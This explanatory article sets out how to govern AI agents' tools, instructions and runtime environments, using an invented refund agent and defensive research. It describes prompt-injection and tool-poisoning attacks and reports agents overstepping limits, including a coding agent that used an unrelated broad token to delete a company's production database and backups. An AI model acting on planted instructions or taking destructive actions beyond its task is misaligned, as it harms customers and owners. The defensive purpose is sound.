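# Environment Governance for AI Agents: Controlling Tools, Instructions and Runtime Environments

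## What surrounds the model in an AI agent

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as fixing a fault in a program or answering a customer's complaint. On its own, the model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file, look up an order or send an email. A second program, the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the actions the model requests and returns the results. What an agent does therefore depends on its model, the tools the model can call, the instructions the model receives, and the runtime environment, meaning the machine, files, network access and credentials available while the agent runs.

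"Environment governance" is the work of specifying, versioning, restricting and logging those surroundings. The name is not settled. IT departments have long done much of this work as configuration management, which means recording and controlling the versions of a system's parts. In *Agent tool governance*, the software company GitLab uses "tool governance" for a feature that sorts tools into read, write and delete categories and applies a rule whenever an agent calls one. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, use "runtime governance" for a more demanding practice, in which software evaluates each proposed action in light of the steps before it. The names for the parts also vary. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, distinguishes the harness from the environment (the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts) and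 from the platform (the channel that delivers the agent to its users), and notes that people often use the three words interchangeably. Comparing two organisations' policies therefore requires first checking what each counts as the environment.

### One request, from email to reply

Take an invented example. An online shop runs an agent that handles 1,000 customer emails a day, most of them about refunds. A tool is a function the model can ask the harness to run, and the shop's developers first offer this invented refund agent six:

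- `read_ticket` opens a customer's email.
- `look_up_order` returns the details of an order.
- `issue_refund` pays money back to a customer.
- `send_email` sends a message.
- `web_search` searches the public web.
- `run_sql` runs commands in the database language SQL on the shop's database. It has write access, so it can change and delete records as well as read them.

When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the harness first builds an input for the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, does this, and the refund agent's harness would do much the same. The input begins with general instructions and a list of tool definitions, followed by a message about permissions, any further instructions from the developer or user, a short description of the local machine and, last, the user's message. Each message has a role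 that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. A tool definition consists of a name, a description and a format for the arguments, while the code behind the tool stays with the harness.

The instruction stack is everything in that input besides the user's message. The term comes from Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, reports that the user's sentence made up 0.03% of one request they captured from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

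The model now either writes a final answer or requests a tool call. For the kettle ticket, it first requests `read_ticket`, with the ticket number as the argument. The harness runs the function, appends the email's text to the input and sends the whole input back to the model. The model then requests `look_up_order`, and the harness appends the order. Next, the model requests `issue_refund`, with an order number and an amount, and then `send_email`. After the fourth result, the model writes a closing message instead of requesting another tool call, and the loop stops.

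Bolin explains that Codex sends the full history again at every step because it does not rely on the model's provider to store the earlier part of the conversation. The harness therefore controls what reaches the model. Proposed actions also take effect only when the harness runs them, so a refund is just text until the harness runs `issue_refund`. A drawback of the loop is that every tool result joins the material that steers the next step, and the harness's owner did not write most of those results.

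Some tools come from outside the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. If the shop's payment company ran such a server, the harness could fetch the definition of `issue_refund` from the server and list it alongside the definitions of the shop's own tools. The two kinds of tool look much alike to the model, but their protections may differ considerably. Codex, for example, has a sandbox, an isolated runtime environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. The sandbox applies only to Codex's own tool for running commands, so tools from MCP servers have to supply their own guardrails.

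### The same model in different surroundings

Small changes to instructions can greatly change an agent's behaviour. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex CLI on projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. Claude Code's choices matched the existing code 7.5% of the time and Codex CLI's 0.8%. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised these figures to 94.4% and 88.3%. Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the outdated file in 20 of its 80 runs without the added sentence and in none with it. The project's original tests failed after 17 of those 20 rewrites.

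A single instruction can also make an agent worse. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the input, to make the agent less wordy. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the line capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100 unless the task needed more detail. Wider testing later found a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic withdrew the line after four days. It was one of three product changes behind six weeks of complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that none of the three changed the model's weights.

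Tools more directly determine what an agent can do. Without `issue_refund`, the invented refund agent could answer the owner of the cracked kettle politely and pass the case to a colleague, but it could not issue the refund. With `run_sql`, it could mark the order as refunded in the database without moving any money. The runtime environment also affects what an agent can do. The team behind Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems, describes a case in which the prompt forbade the agent to send data to an outside service, but the network allowed it and the agent sent the data. The team now blocks outgoing traffic by default, so the same attempt would fail.

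The harness as a whole can greatly affect the quality of an agent's work, but the effect varies with the task and the model. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44% on a task called Outlier Memo Detection without a harness, 10% in a harness called OpenCode and 100% in another called mini-SWE-agent. On a different task, mini-SWE-agent lowered the same model's score from 58% to 42%. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses and found that the gap between the best and worst was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39.2 points for a tenth.

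Such comparisons also need a check for chance variation, which Liu and Han (2026) made in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running the same harness twice. Across seven models and three harnesses, switching harness changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. Where their data could bound the difference, it was 2 to 5 points. OpenCode was an exception, trailing by 8 to 9 points on one model and leading by 14 on another, and costs sometimes differed by a factor of three or four. A five-point gap between two harnesses may therefore be mostly luck, but a jump from 10% to 100% is hard to explain by chance.

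These scores measure whether an agent finishes its task, but governance also has to consider what else the agent could have done along the way, which they don't measure. A harness update can change that too. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a new release can change which tools are available, how the harness manages the model's input and when the loop ends, even though the model stays the same.

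### Range of actions and autonomy

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's range of actions from its autonomy, which people often treat as one property when they call an agent "powerful" or "autonomous". An agent's range of actions, which IMDA calls its "action-space", is the set of things it can do, and depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Its autonomy is its freedom to choose among those things, and depends on its instructions and how closely people are involved. Either can be large while the other is small, as four versions of the invented refund agent show.

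| | Narrow range of actions | Wide range of actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Little autonomy** | Reads emails and orders in a fixed sequence; a person approves each step | Has all six tools; follows a fixed procedure, and a person approves each call |
| **Much autonomy** | Reads emails and orders as it sees fit and drafts a reply; cannot send it or pay | Has all six tools; decides alone which to use and when |

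The distinction matters because the remedies differ. IMDA lists autonomy among the factors that make an error more likely, and the scope of an agent's actions among those that make an error more serious. A manager worried about the agent in the bottom right-hand corner can add an approval step, but this leaves the range of actions unchanged and relies on somebody reading the requests carefully. The manager can instead remove `run_sql`, which eliminates one kind of accident however freely the agent chooses among the remaining tools.

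### Written and enforced limits

Suppose the shop does not want the agent to delete records. It can put "do not delete records" in the instructions, a written limit that works only as far as the model follows it. Or it can give the agent no function that deletes records, an enforced limit that software applies whatever the model outputs. Claude Code has both kinds. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions shape what the model tries to do, while Claude Code enforces the permission rules. A rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's view, while a narrower rule leaves the tool there and blocks particular calls.

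Uppala (2026) measured the difference in *Prompts Don't Protect* by giving three models 200 tasks designed to tempt an agent into using a tool outside its job, together with long lists of permitted and forbidden tools. With no guidance, the models picked a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. When the instructions named every permitted tool and prohibited the rest, the figure fell to 4.0% for the best model and 37.0% for the worst. When a program removed the forbidden tools from the list, it fell to 0%. In one task, a message from a supposed chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the refund tool.

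These percentages need careful interpretation because the models were small or are now old, and the main test forced them to call a tool, so they could not decline. In a follow-up without that constraint, Uppala gave them ordinary requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases, both with the written list alone and with the filtered list. The 0% was to be expected, since a model cannot choose a tool it is not offered. This is the advantage of an enforced limit. Its strength does not vary with the model, so nobody has to measure it again when a new model is released.

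Written limits can also fail when a request is worded differently from the prohibition. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) tested prohibitions on changing six settings. With no prohibition, 17 of 36 requests that named the settings succeeded. A prohibition that also named them stopped all 36, but 10 of 36 requests that described the effect instead still succeeded. A prohibition that described the effects stopped every request that did the same, but let through 19 of 36 that named the settings. With both prohibitions in place, 4 of 36 requests still succeeded.

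Enforced limits also have gaps, because they cover only what somebody thought to specify. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) studied agents that handle trade documents under data-protection duties. Protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when the duties were stated only in the prompt, and in none of 105 when software applied them to the tool calls. But sensitive values outside the named fields still came through in all 7 cases that tested for them. Kaptein and colleagues also object that ordinary access control ignores sequences of actions. An agent allowed to read a database and send email can leak customer data, even though each permission is reasonable by itself.

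Software cannot enforce everything a shop might want. "Be generous when a parcel arrives damaged" calls for judgement, so it belongs in the instructions. The payment function should reject refunds above a set maximum if exceeding it would have serious consequences, since applying that limit takes no judgement.

### Least privilege and prompt injection

Least privilege, an old rule in computer security, means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Agents make the rule easy to break by accident because they often inherit whatever access their surroundings contain. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) recounts an anonymised case in which three developers had switched off the approval step for their coding agents, on machines that also held credentials for live databases. Two of the agents issued commands to delete whole tables in production. The company lost nothing, but only because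 the tables were temporary ones that the developers meant to rebuild. The credentials on the machines gave the agents far more access than debugging required, though one case can't establish how common such incidents are. The refund agent's `run_sql` also gives it more access than it needs. The agent can already find the kettle order with `look_up_order`, and write access to the database also lets it alter the rest of the shop's records.

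Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. Anthropic describes it as an attacker's attempt to override an assistant's instructions by inserting malicious text. It works because the model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as parts of one long input, and the roles attached to them guide the model but don't bind it. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that opens a support ticket containing planted instructions and discloses account data. The invented refund agent opens 1,000 emails a day, and anyone can write to the shop. It can read customers' records through `run_sql` and pass them on through `send_email`, so an attacker who planted an instruction would need no tools beyond those the developers had already supplied.

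## Choosing which tools an agent gets

The developers of the invented refund agent gave it six tools because each looked useful. Starting from the job produces a shorter list. The shop writes down the steps of a refund, picks the narrowest tool that can perform each step, and drops the rest. For each remaining tool, it then asks how much harm a wrong call could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it before it took effect.

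| Step | Narrowest tool | Harm from a wrong call | Can anyone undo it? | Can a person review every call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the complaint | `read_ticket` | Low by itself | Yes, nothing changes | No need |
| Find the order | `look_up_order` | High if another customer's details get out | Not once they have left the shop | No, up to 1,000 a day |
| Pay the customer | `issue_refund` | The amount paid | Rarely | Only for large refunds |
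| Tell the customer | `send_email`, or something narrower | High if it can carry any text to any address | No | No, up to 1,000 a day |

No step requires `web_search` or `run_sql`, so the developers remove both. Staff can handle the unusual cases where `run_sql` would help, such as an order shipped in two parcels, or the developers can extend `look_up_order` to cover them. IMDA gives a similar example of a coding assistant that may not need broad web search because it already has up-to-date documentation. The broadest tool an agent can have is control of a computer and browser, which lets it do almost anything a person could do at the same screen. Granting that control largely defeats the purpose of restricting the agent's other tools.

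If the shop keeps `run_sql` alongside `look_up_order`, the model may use it even when the narrower tool would do. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could complete the task. They made the narrow tools fail temporarily, for example with connection errors. In more than 30% of scenarios, six of the models used a broad tool within five turns while an untried narrow one remained. The small model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%.

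GPT-5.2's rate stayed below 10%, but most of its lapses came after narrow tools had failed. It chose a broad tool 5 times at the outset, 13 times after trying one narrow tool and 35 times after trying two. Instructions to prefer minimal privileges helped, but less after calls began to fail. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It lowered one small model's rate from 68.8% to 62.5% and raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. The best model in the test, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, rarely made the mistake, so an organization using a strong model faces less of this risk. However, removing the broad tool has no downside when a narrow one is enough.

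Some tools are needed at only one point in the task. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools a model can see as its standing authority, and proposes exposing high-risk tools only when the task calls for them. The shop's harness could leave `issue_refund` off the list until `look_up_order` has returned an order.

### When a credential reaches further than the tool

A narrow tool may use a credential that permits far more than the tool's name suggests. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, discovered this on 24 April 2026, according to the founder's account in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes. It hit a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at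 Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

The agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's tokens gave access to its whole programming interface, including the ability to delete volumes. With a single call that took nine seconds, the agent deleted the live database that customers relied on. The call also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

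Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token and that the deletion ran immediately, and reports that Railway has since recovered the data. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but its API did not until Railway changed it after the incident. Anyone scoring a tool for reversibility therefore has to check which interface the agent will use.

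The agent's written "confession" is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model asked for an explanation writes one afterwards, whatever led to the call. Crane treats the confession as proof that the agent broke its safety rules, but the one system rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive git commands (git is a program that tracks versions of code), and the deletion was a request to Railway. Written limits can fail this way because their wording may not cover an action, whereas a token restricted to web domains would have blocked the deletion.

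A similar accident happened with a newer model. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

### Sorting actions and agents into tiers

The three scoring questions come from Dayos, a Singapore company that automates business software. IMDA describes how Dayos replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Before launch, staff scored every type of ticket for the severity of a mistake, its reversibility and the feasibility of human review. The scores put each type into one of three tiers:

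- **60% of tickets**, such as password resets and status enquiries, were low in severity and fully reversible. The agent proposes a fix and the employee who asked for help confirms it or pushes back. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample biweekly.
- **30% of tickets**, such as failed connections between systems, were moderate in severity and partly reversible. The agent checks logs and writes up a diagnosis with a proposed fix, which an engineer must approve.
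- **10% of tickets**, such as security changes and new releases of live software, were high in severity and hard to reverse. The agent does not touch them.

Some of these scores depend on assumptions about who is asking. A password reset is reversible if the account's owner requested it. An impostor who requested one could read the owner's mailbox within minutes, and an audit days later would only show what had happened. The tier is safe only if the system checks identity before the agent acts.

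MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts whole agents, rather than individual actions, into five levels of agency, based on factors such as what the agent may do, which data it sees and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a light review. Those at the middle levels go through MSD's established AI impact assessment, and those at higher levels may also need testing and a review by the team responsible for the company's overall IT design. For the highest levels, MSD is building software that enforces policy while the agent runs, and it will not enable those levels until the software is in place. By default, agents built into outside vendors' products must stay within those products.

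One level per agent is practical for a company with many agents, but it can hide a dangerous tool among harmless ones. The refund agent, for example, mostly reads emails, but it can also pay out money. A small team can score each action instead, as Dayos did. IMDA gives no error rates for either scheme, so both are only examples of practice, and there is no evidence yet that tiers reduce harm.

Whether an agent should get a tool often depends on whether people can review its actions. If the shop's staff took two minutes to check each proposed refund, checking 1,000 a day would take more than 33 hours. They could review the large refunds properly but would have to rush the rest.

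### Why tools are riskier in combination

Scoring the risk of each tool separately misses what the tools can do together. For example, `read_ticket` lets a stranger's text reach the model, even though it looks harmless because it changes nothing.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, a successful prompt injection can make it fetch private data with one tool and send it out with another.

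The outward channel is often the hardest of the three to spot. Any tool that makes web requests can serve as one, even if it only loads images, because the model can write stolen data into the web address. GitHub's MCP server had all three properties by itself. It could read both public issues, which anyone can file, and private code repositories, and it could publish data from those repositories in proposed code changes. Willison notes that vendors usually fixed such flaws by closing the outward channel. A vendor cannot do that for a customer who combines tools from several suppliers, even when none of the tools is malicious.

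Filters on incoming text have performed poorly in tests, which makes them a weak substitute for limiting an agent's tools. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested filters on 8,400 realistic emails in two versions that differed by a single clause. One version claimed authority for its request and the other was neutral, and neither contained stock phrases such as "ignore all instructions". On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the filter Prompt Guard scored 0.43 at telling the versions apart, and its successor scored 0.59. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a larger test by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adjusting each attack until it worked. According to the original reports, almost no attacks had succeeded against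 most of these defences, but the researchers got through most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

Software can enforce Willison's rule when it assigns permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a filter that removes any set of permissions that would complete the trifecta. Its example is an agent that has to look up a security flaw online and check whether the company's AI training system is affected. Such an agent might have access to both the internet and the company's model weights, the files that make up a trained model. A policy rule could deny the internet to any agent that accesses the weights, but somebody must then split the job in two or do part of it by hand.

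Willison later pointed out that the trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker could get the refund agent to pay a false claim without stealing any data.

#### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test to include changes. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
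- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state (delete a file or pay a refund, for example) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision by a person or another reliable check. Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's email and sends replies. Its developers could let it read only messages from trusted senders, give it no access to real private data, or require the user to approve any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. The first option would not work for the refund agent, because the shop's customers are strangers.

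Willison liked the rule but soon objected, commenting as simonw in the Hacker News thread *New prompt injection papers*, that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe". An attacker could still do harm through such an agent, even if it had no access to private data. For example, an agent that reads public reviews and edits a shop's product pages might be tricked into posting a false safety notice.

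The rule also does not prevent an agent's own mistakes. PocketOS's agent destroyed the company's database by mistake, although it had only two of the properties. It had access to sensitive systems and could change them, but nothing in Crane's account suggests that an attacker had planted text for it to read. Meta's post lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the threats that the rule leaves open, and describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

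Human supervision, the fallback, is also weak where people approve requests without reading them, as Meta acknowledges. And the limit applies to a single session, but files remain after the session ends. If an agent saves an attacker's text on Monday and reads it back on Tuesday in a session with access to customer records, Tuesday's session also contains untrustworthy input.

Another way to keep the properties apart is to divide the tools among several agents. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), which treats the Rule of Two as a rule of thumb, places each agent and each tool in its own compartment on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. An agent can use only the tools and contact only the agents it has explicit permission for. A payment needs two agents, so one compromised agent cannot pay by itself. An attacker might still manipulate the second agent if the first passes along the attacker's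 text, so the message between them should be a form with fixed fields.

### Experiments on restricting tools

Removing tools can stop attacks, but it may also stop legitimate work. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured both effects on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. In 629 of the benchmark's recorded runs, an attacker hid instructions in the material the agent read. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024.

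In Shavit's approach, a model writes a plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. The plan lists the permitted tools (an allowlist) and, where the request allows it, limits their arguments and order. Ordinary code then checks every call against the plan. The table compares three versions of this approach with defences included in AgentDojo, on 76 tasks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
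|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| A filter that looks for injections | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| A model picks the tools before the run | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| Shavit: allowlist | 9.6% | 60.1% (estimate) |
| Shavit: allowlist and argument limits, with private reads exempt | 4.3% | 48.7% to 61.4% (estimate) |
| Shavit: allowlist, argument limits and fixed order | 2.0% | 41.7% to 49.1% (estimate) |

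Picking the tools in advance cut successful attacks by about six-sevenths without measurably reducing the number of tasks completed. The injection filter gave similar protection, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with it. Shavit's own figures are harder to compare because they come from replaying old recordings, which cannot show what the agent would have done after a call was blocked. They overstate security, because the attack might still have succeeded by another route, and overstate the loss of completed tasks, because the agent might have finished legitimate work with another tool.

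The allowlist blocked 16.2% of ordinary tasks, mostly because the plan had left out a tool the task needed. Many of these false alarms involved tools that only read the user's own data. Exempting those tools reduced blocked tasks to 8.8%, while the share of attacks that reached a harmful step stayed at 9.6%. Also exempting the tool that opens web pages raised attack success in the strictest version from 2.0% to 5.8%, because a web address can carry data out. A company that sorts its tools into "read" and "write" should therefore treat web access as a way of sending data.

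Fixing the order of calls blocked more additional tasks than any other restriction. It raised the share of blocked tasks from 16.2% to 31.1% but reduced attack success by only about two percentage points. Limiting arguments more than halved the attacks that got through the allowlist without blocking any more tasks, though it flagged more calls for review.

Newer models may need this protection less. When Shavit ran the same attack against GPT-5.2 with no defence, the model followed the planted instruction in 0 of 20 runs. Given that result, *Dynamic Capability Scoping* goes too far in calling an agent with the full trifecta "unconditionally exploitable". But 20 runs is a small sample, and the attack was a published one that nobody had adapted to the model. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) used more carefully crafted attacks on four models, with 500 attempts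 per model in each of two set-ups. On average, 90.55% succeeded against agents that decided one step at a time and 79.05% against agents that planned first. The more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate because they followed complicated instructions better.

The refund agent needs a low failure rate because attackers can keep trying. If one planted instruction in 1,000 worked, an attacker sending 100 emails a day would succeed about once every ten days.

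In AgentDojo, the user is trustworthy and the attack arrives in a document or web page. The shop's agent takes its request from a customer's email, which is also untrusted text, so a model that picked tools after reading the email might pick the ones an attacker asked for. The shop should therefore choose the agent's tools in advance, based on the job it has to do.

### The refund agent's final tools

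The original six tools give an attacker several ways to steal data. `web_search` appears twice in the table below because it both brings in pages that strangers wrote and sends requests to outside computers.

| | Original tools | Revised tools |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in untrusted text | `read_ticket`, `web_search` | `read_ticket` |
| Reach private data | `look_up_order`, `run_sql` | `look_up_order` |
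| Send data out | `send_email`, `web_search` | `send_template_reply` |
| Combinations | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |

Removing `web_search` and `run_sql` leaves only one combination. Replacing `send_email` with `send_template_reply` then narrows the remaining channel, because the model can no longer choose the recipient or write free text. The model chooses one of the shop's standard messages, and software fills in the order number and amount and sends the message to whoever wrote the ticket.

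That last combination is still unsafe. Suppose an attacker writes to the shop and asks about order 10482, which belongs to somebody else. The agent looks up the order and sends the details to the attacker, who opened the ticket. This attack works without prompt injection. The template limits how much information leaks but does not prevent the leak.

The fix is to restrict `look_up_order` to the sender's verified account. The customer logs in to open a ticket, the harness attaches the account number, and the function returns only that account's orders, whatever number the model supplies. The "From" line of an email cannot verify the sender because anyone can forge it. An attacker who takes full control of the model can then retrieve only their own records.

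Refunds need separate limits. The agent reads strangers' emails, has access to the payment system and can move money, so it has all three properties in Meta's rule. Software can check that an order exists, belongs to the sender and has not already had a refund, but not whether the kettle was cracked, and staff cannot inspect 1,000 claims a day. The shop decides to pay small claims automatically and limit the total it could lose.

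With automatic refunds of up to $50 and one refund per ticket, 1,000 false or manipulated claims could cost 1,000 × $50 = $50,000 in a day. A total cap of $5,000 a day reduces the worst case to a tenth of that, or 100 refunds at the maximum amount. Both limits belong in the code behind `issue_refund`. The invented agent ends up with four tools:

- `read_ticket` opens the ticket the agent is working on.
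- `look_up_order` returns orders from the sender's verified account only.
- `issue_refund` pays up to $50, once per order, to the card that paid for it, and no more than $5,000 a day across all tickets. It passes anything above these limits to staff.
- `send_template_reply` sends a standard message to the ticket's sender.

The daily cap can delay refunds to honest customers. If genuine refunds usually total $4,000 a day, a busy day after a bad delivery could pass $5,000, and the remaining customers would have to wait for staff. An attacker could use up the cap early in the morning to cause the same delay. The cap resets each day, so unnoticed fraud could cost $35,000 in a week. The payment function should therefore alert a person as soon as the total reaches the limit.

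## Approving outside tools and catching changes to them

The shop's developers can read and test the code of their own tools, but they have less control over a tool that another company runs. Suppose the invented shop moves its order records to a warehouse company, so `look_up_order` now comes from that company's MCP server. The harness still attaches the customer's verified account number to every call. But the warehouse company now writes the tool's description and the code that answers the call, and it can change either without asking the shop.

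### How an agent discovers a server's tools

The current version of the MCP specification dates from 28 July 2026. The next is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). The harness sends a server a `tools/list` request to find out what it offers, and the server replies with a definition of each tool. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition may include, besides the name, description and argument format, a title and icons for display to people, an output format, and annotations about how the tool behaves, such as a read-only label. Tool names should be unique within a server, but tools on different servers may share a name.

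A tool's code stays on the server, so the harness cannot check whether it matches the tool's definition. The specification therefore requires harnesses to treat annotations, such as a "read-only" label, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

A server may change its list of tools at any time. It should then notify any harness that has subscribed to such notices, but other harnesses get no notice, and a dishonest supplier can choose not to send one. Honest suppliers have ordinary reasons to change the list. *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the coding agent Cursor, gives the examples of a server that reveals more tools after the user logs in and one that offers tools suited to the type of project it finds. The thread complains that Cursor ignored change notices in the middle of a session.

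Servers may also show different tools to different credentials. A reviewer logged in as an administrator could approve one list while the refund agent receives another, so the reviewer should request the list with the agent's own credential. Since July, servers may no longer vary the list between connections, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The rule makes servers that follow it easier to review, but a malicious server can still vary its list.

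### Hostile text, later changes and hidden code

Outside tools can do harm in three ways, and each calls for a different check.

Security researchers use the term "tool poisoning" for prompt injection through hostile text in a tool's description. Every description reaches the model, so the text can steer it even if the agent never calls that tool. For example, the warehouse company's server might offer a second tool, `check_stock`, whose description includes an instruction to refund every damaged item without looking up the order. A person who reads the descriptions before approving them has a good chance of catching this, at least when the wording is plain.

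A harmful change to a tool that is already trusted is usually called a **"rug pull"**. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes several forms. A supplier may replace a harmless description after the security review, redirect calls to another computer or add a back door to the code. An attacker may also compromise a software package on which the server depends. A series of small changes can make a tool malicious even if none of them looks alarming by itself. As of March 2026, according to the catalogue, harnesses did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

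**Malicious code behind an unchanged description.** `look_up_order` could return the right order every time and also copy each customer's address to a stranger. Neither the tool's definition nor its reply would reveal this, and the code could have been doing it since before the shop approved the tool.

A July 2026 case shows how much a program's behavior can differ from what its users see, although it involved a coding agent, Grok Build, rather than an MCP server. A researcher known as Cereblab intercepted the agent's traffic and found it uploading the user's code repository in the background while the model worked on its task. Roy and Narang's *AI Agent Governance* reports that the agent had uploaded about 5.1 GiB of a 12 GB test repository before the capture stopped. The upload included files that the researcher had told the agent not to read, because that instruction affected only which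 files the model opened, and the upload did not depend on the model. Turning off the setting "Improve the model" did not stop it either. Roy and Narang write for Docker, which has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells sandboxes for agents, but Cereblab published a test that others can repeat.

### How common the flaws are

The largest recent measurement covers the public MCP registry, a catalogue where anyone can publish a server. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers for patterns that suggest a security flaw and flagged a high-severity flaw in 11.1% of them. After checking a sample of the warnings by hand, Kraishan lowered the estimate to about 7.6%. Most of these servers were exposed to the network without adequate access control, for example because authentication was switched off.

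Checking warnings by hand greatly changed the estimates for some flaws. Only 7 of 42 sampled warnings about command injection, where an attacker slips their own command into a tool's arguments, were real, which lowered the estimate from 1.06% of servers to 0.18%. Surveys that report raw scanner results may therefore overstate how common some flaws are by several times.

The evidence on tool poisoning conflicts. Kraishan's scanner found none, whereas *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports 47 findings across 414 live servers that its auditing software tested in July. The two studies looked at different populations, one through published code and the other through running servers. Kraishan's scanner could also have missed cases. It searched for poisoning in tool definitions, which it extracted from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, and it could not recognise disguised instructions. The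 47 findings in *Exposed by Design* do not necessarily represent 47 servers or 47 attacks. Blatant poisoning is probably rare in the official registry, but nobody has yet established a rate for the servers that agents actually use.

The evidence that servers change is firmer. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent: the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. And 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but a customer cannot tell from the registry whether a move was routine or a takeover. Half of the servers that changed did so on the day of their first release.

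Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity flaw. Careless maintenance could explain both, so frequent changes justify a closer look but don't prove that a server is dangerous.

### Owner, source review and allowlist

Each outside tool needs a named owner who approves it, receives alerts about it and can withdraw it. For `look_up_order`, the owner might be the shop's head of customer service, with a developer to read the technical parts. The owner records what the tool is for, who supplies it and which data it can access. Naming an owner does not stop attacks by itself, and the safeguard fails unnoticed when that person leaves or approves every change without reading it.

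The next step is to read the source code, if the supplier provides it. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) assembled 24 confirmed flaws from public vulnerability records, most of them critical or high in severity. Most were command injection, remote code execution or path traversal, in which a request escapes the folder it should stay in. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source servers. The reviewer should therefore trace each argument from the model to where the code uses it. If the warehouse company's code pasted the order number straight into a database command, a customer could enter a command instead of a number.

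Source review covers only the code the reviewer can see. Kraishan could not obtain code for a third of the registry's servers. Even when a company publishes its code, its live server may run different code, and the review does not cover later versions. Popularity is a poor substitute for review. The scanner flagged high-severity flaws in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers and 18.6% of the second-least popular tenth, with no steady trend across the tenths in between.

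After review, the shop adds the tool to an allowlist, and the harness blocks everything else. Each entry should identify the server by its network address as well as its name, and should list the approved tools individually. If an entry listed only the server, approving `look_up_order` would also approve `check_stock`.

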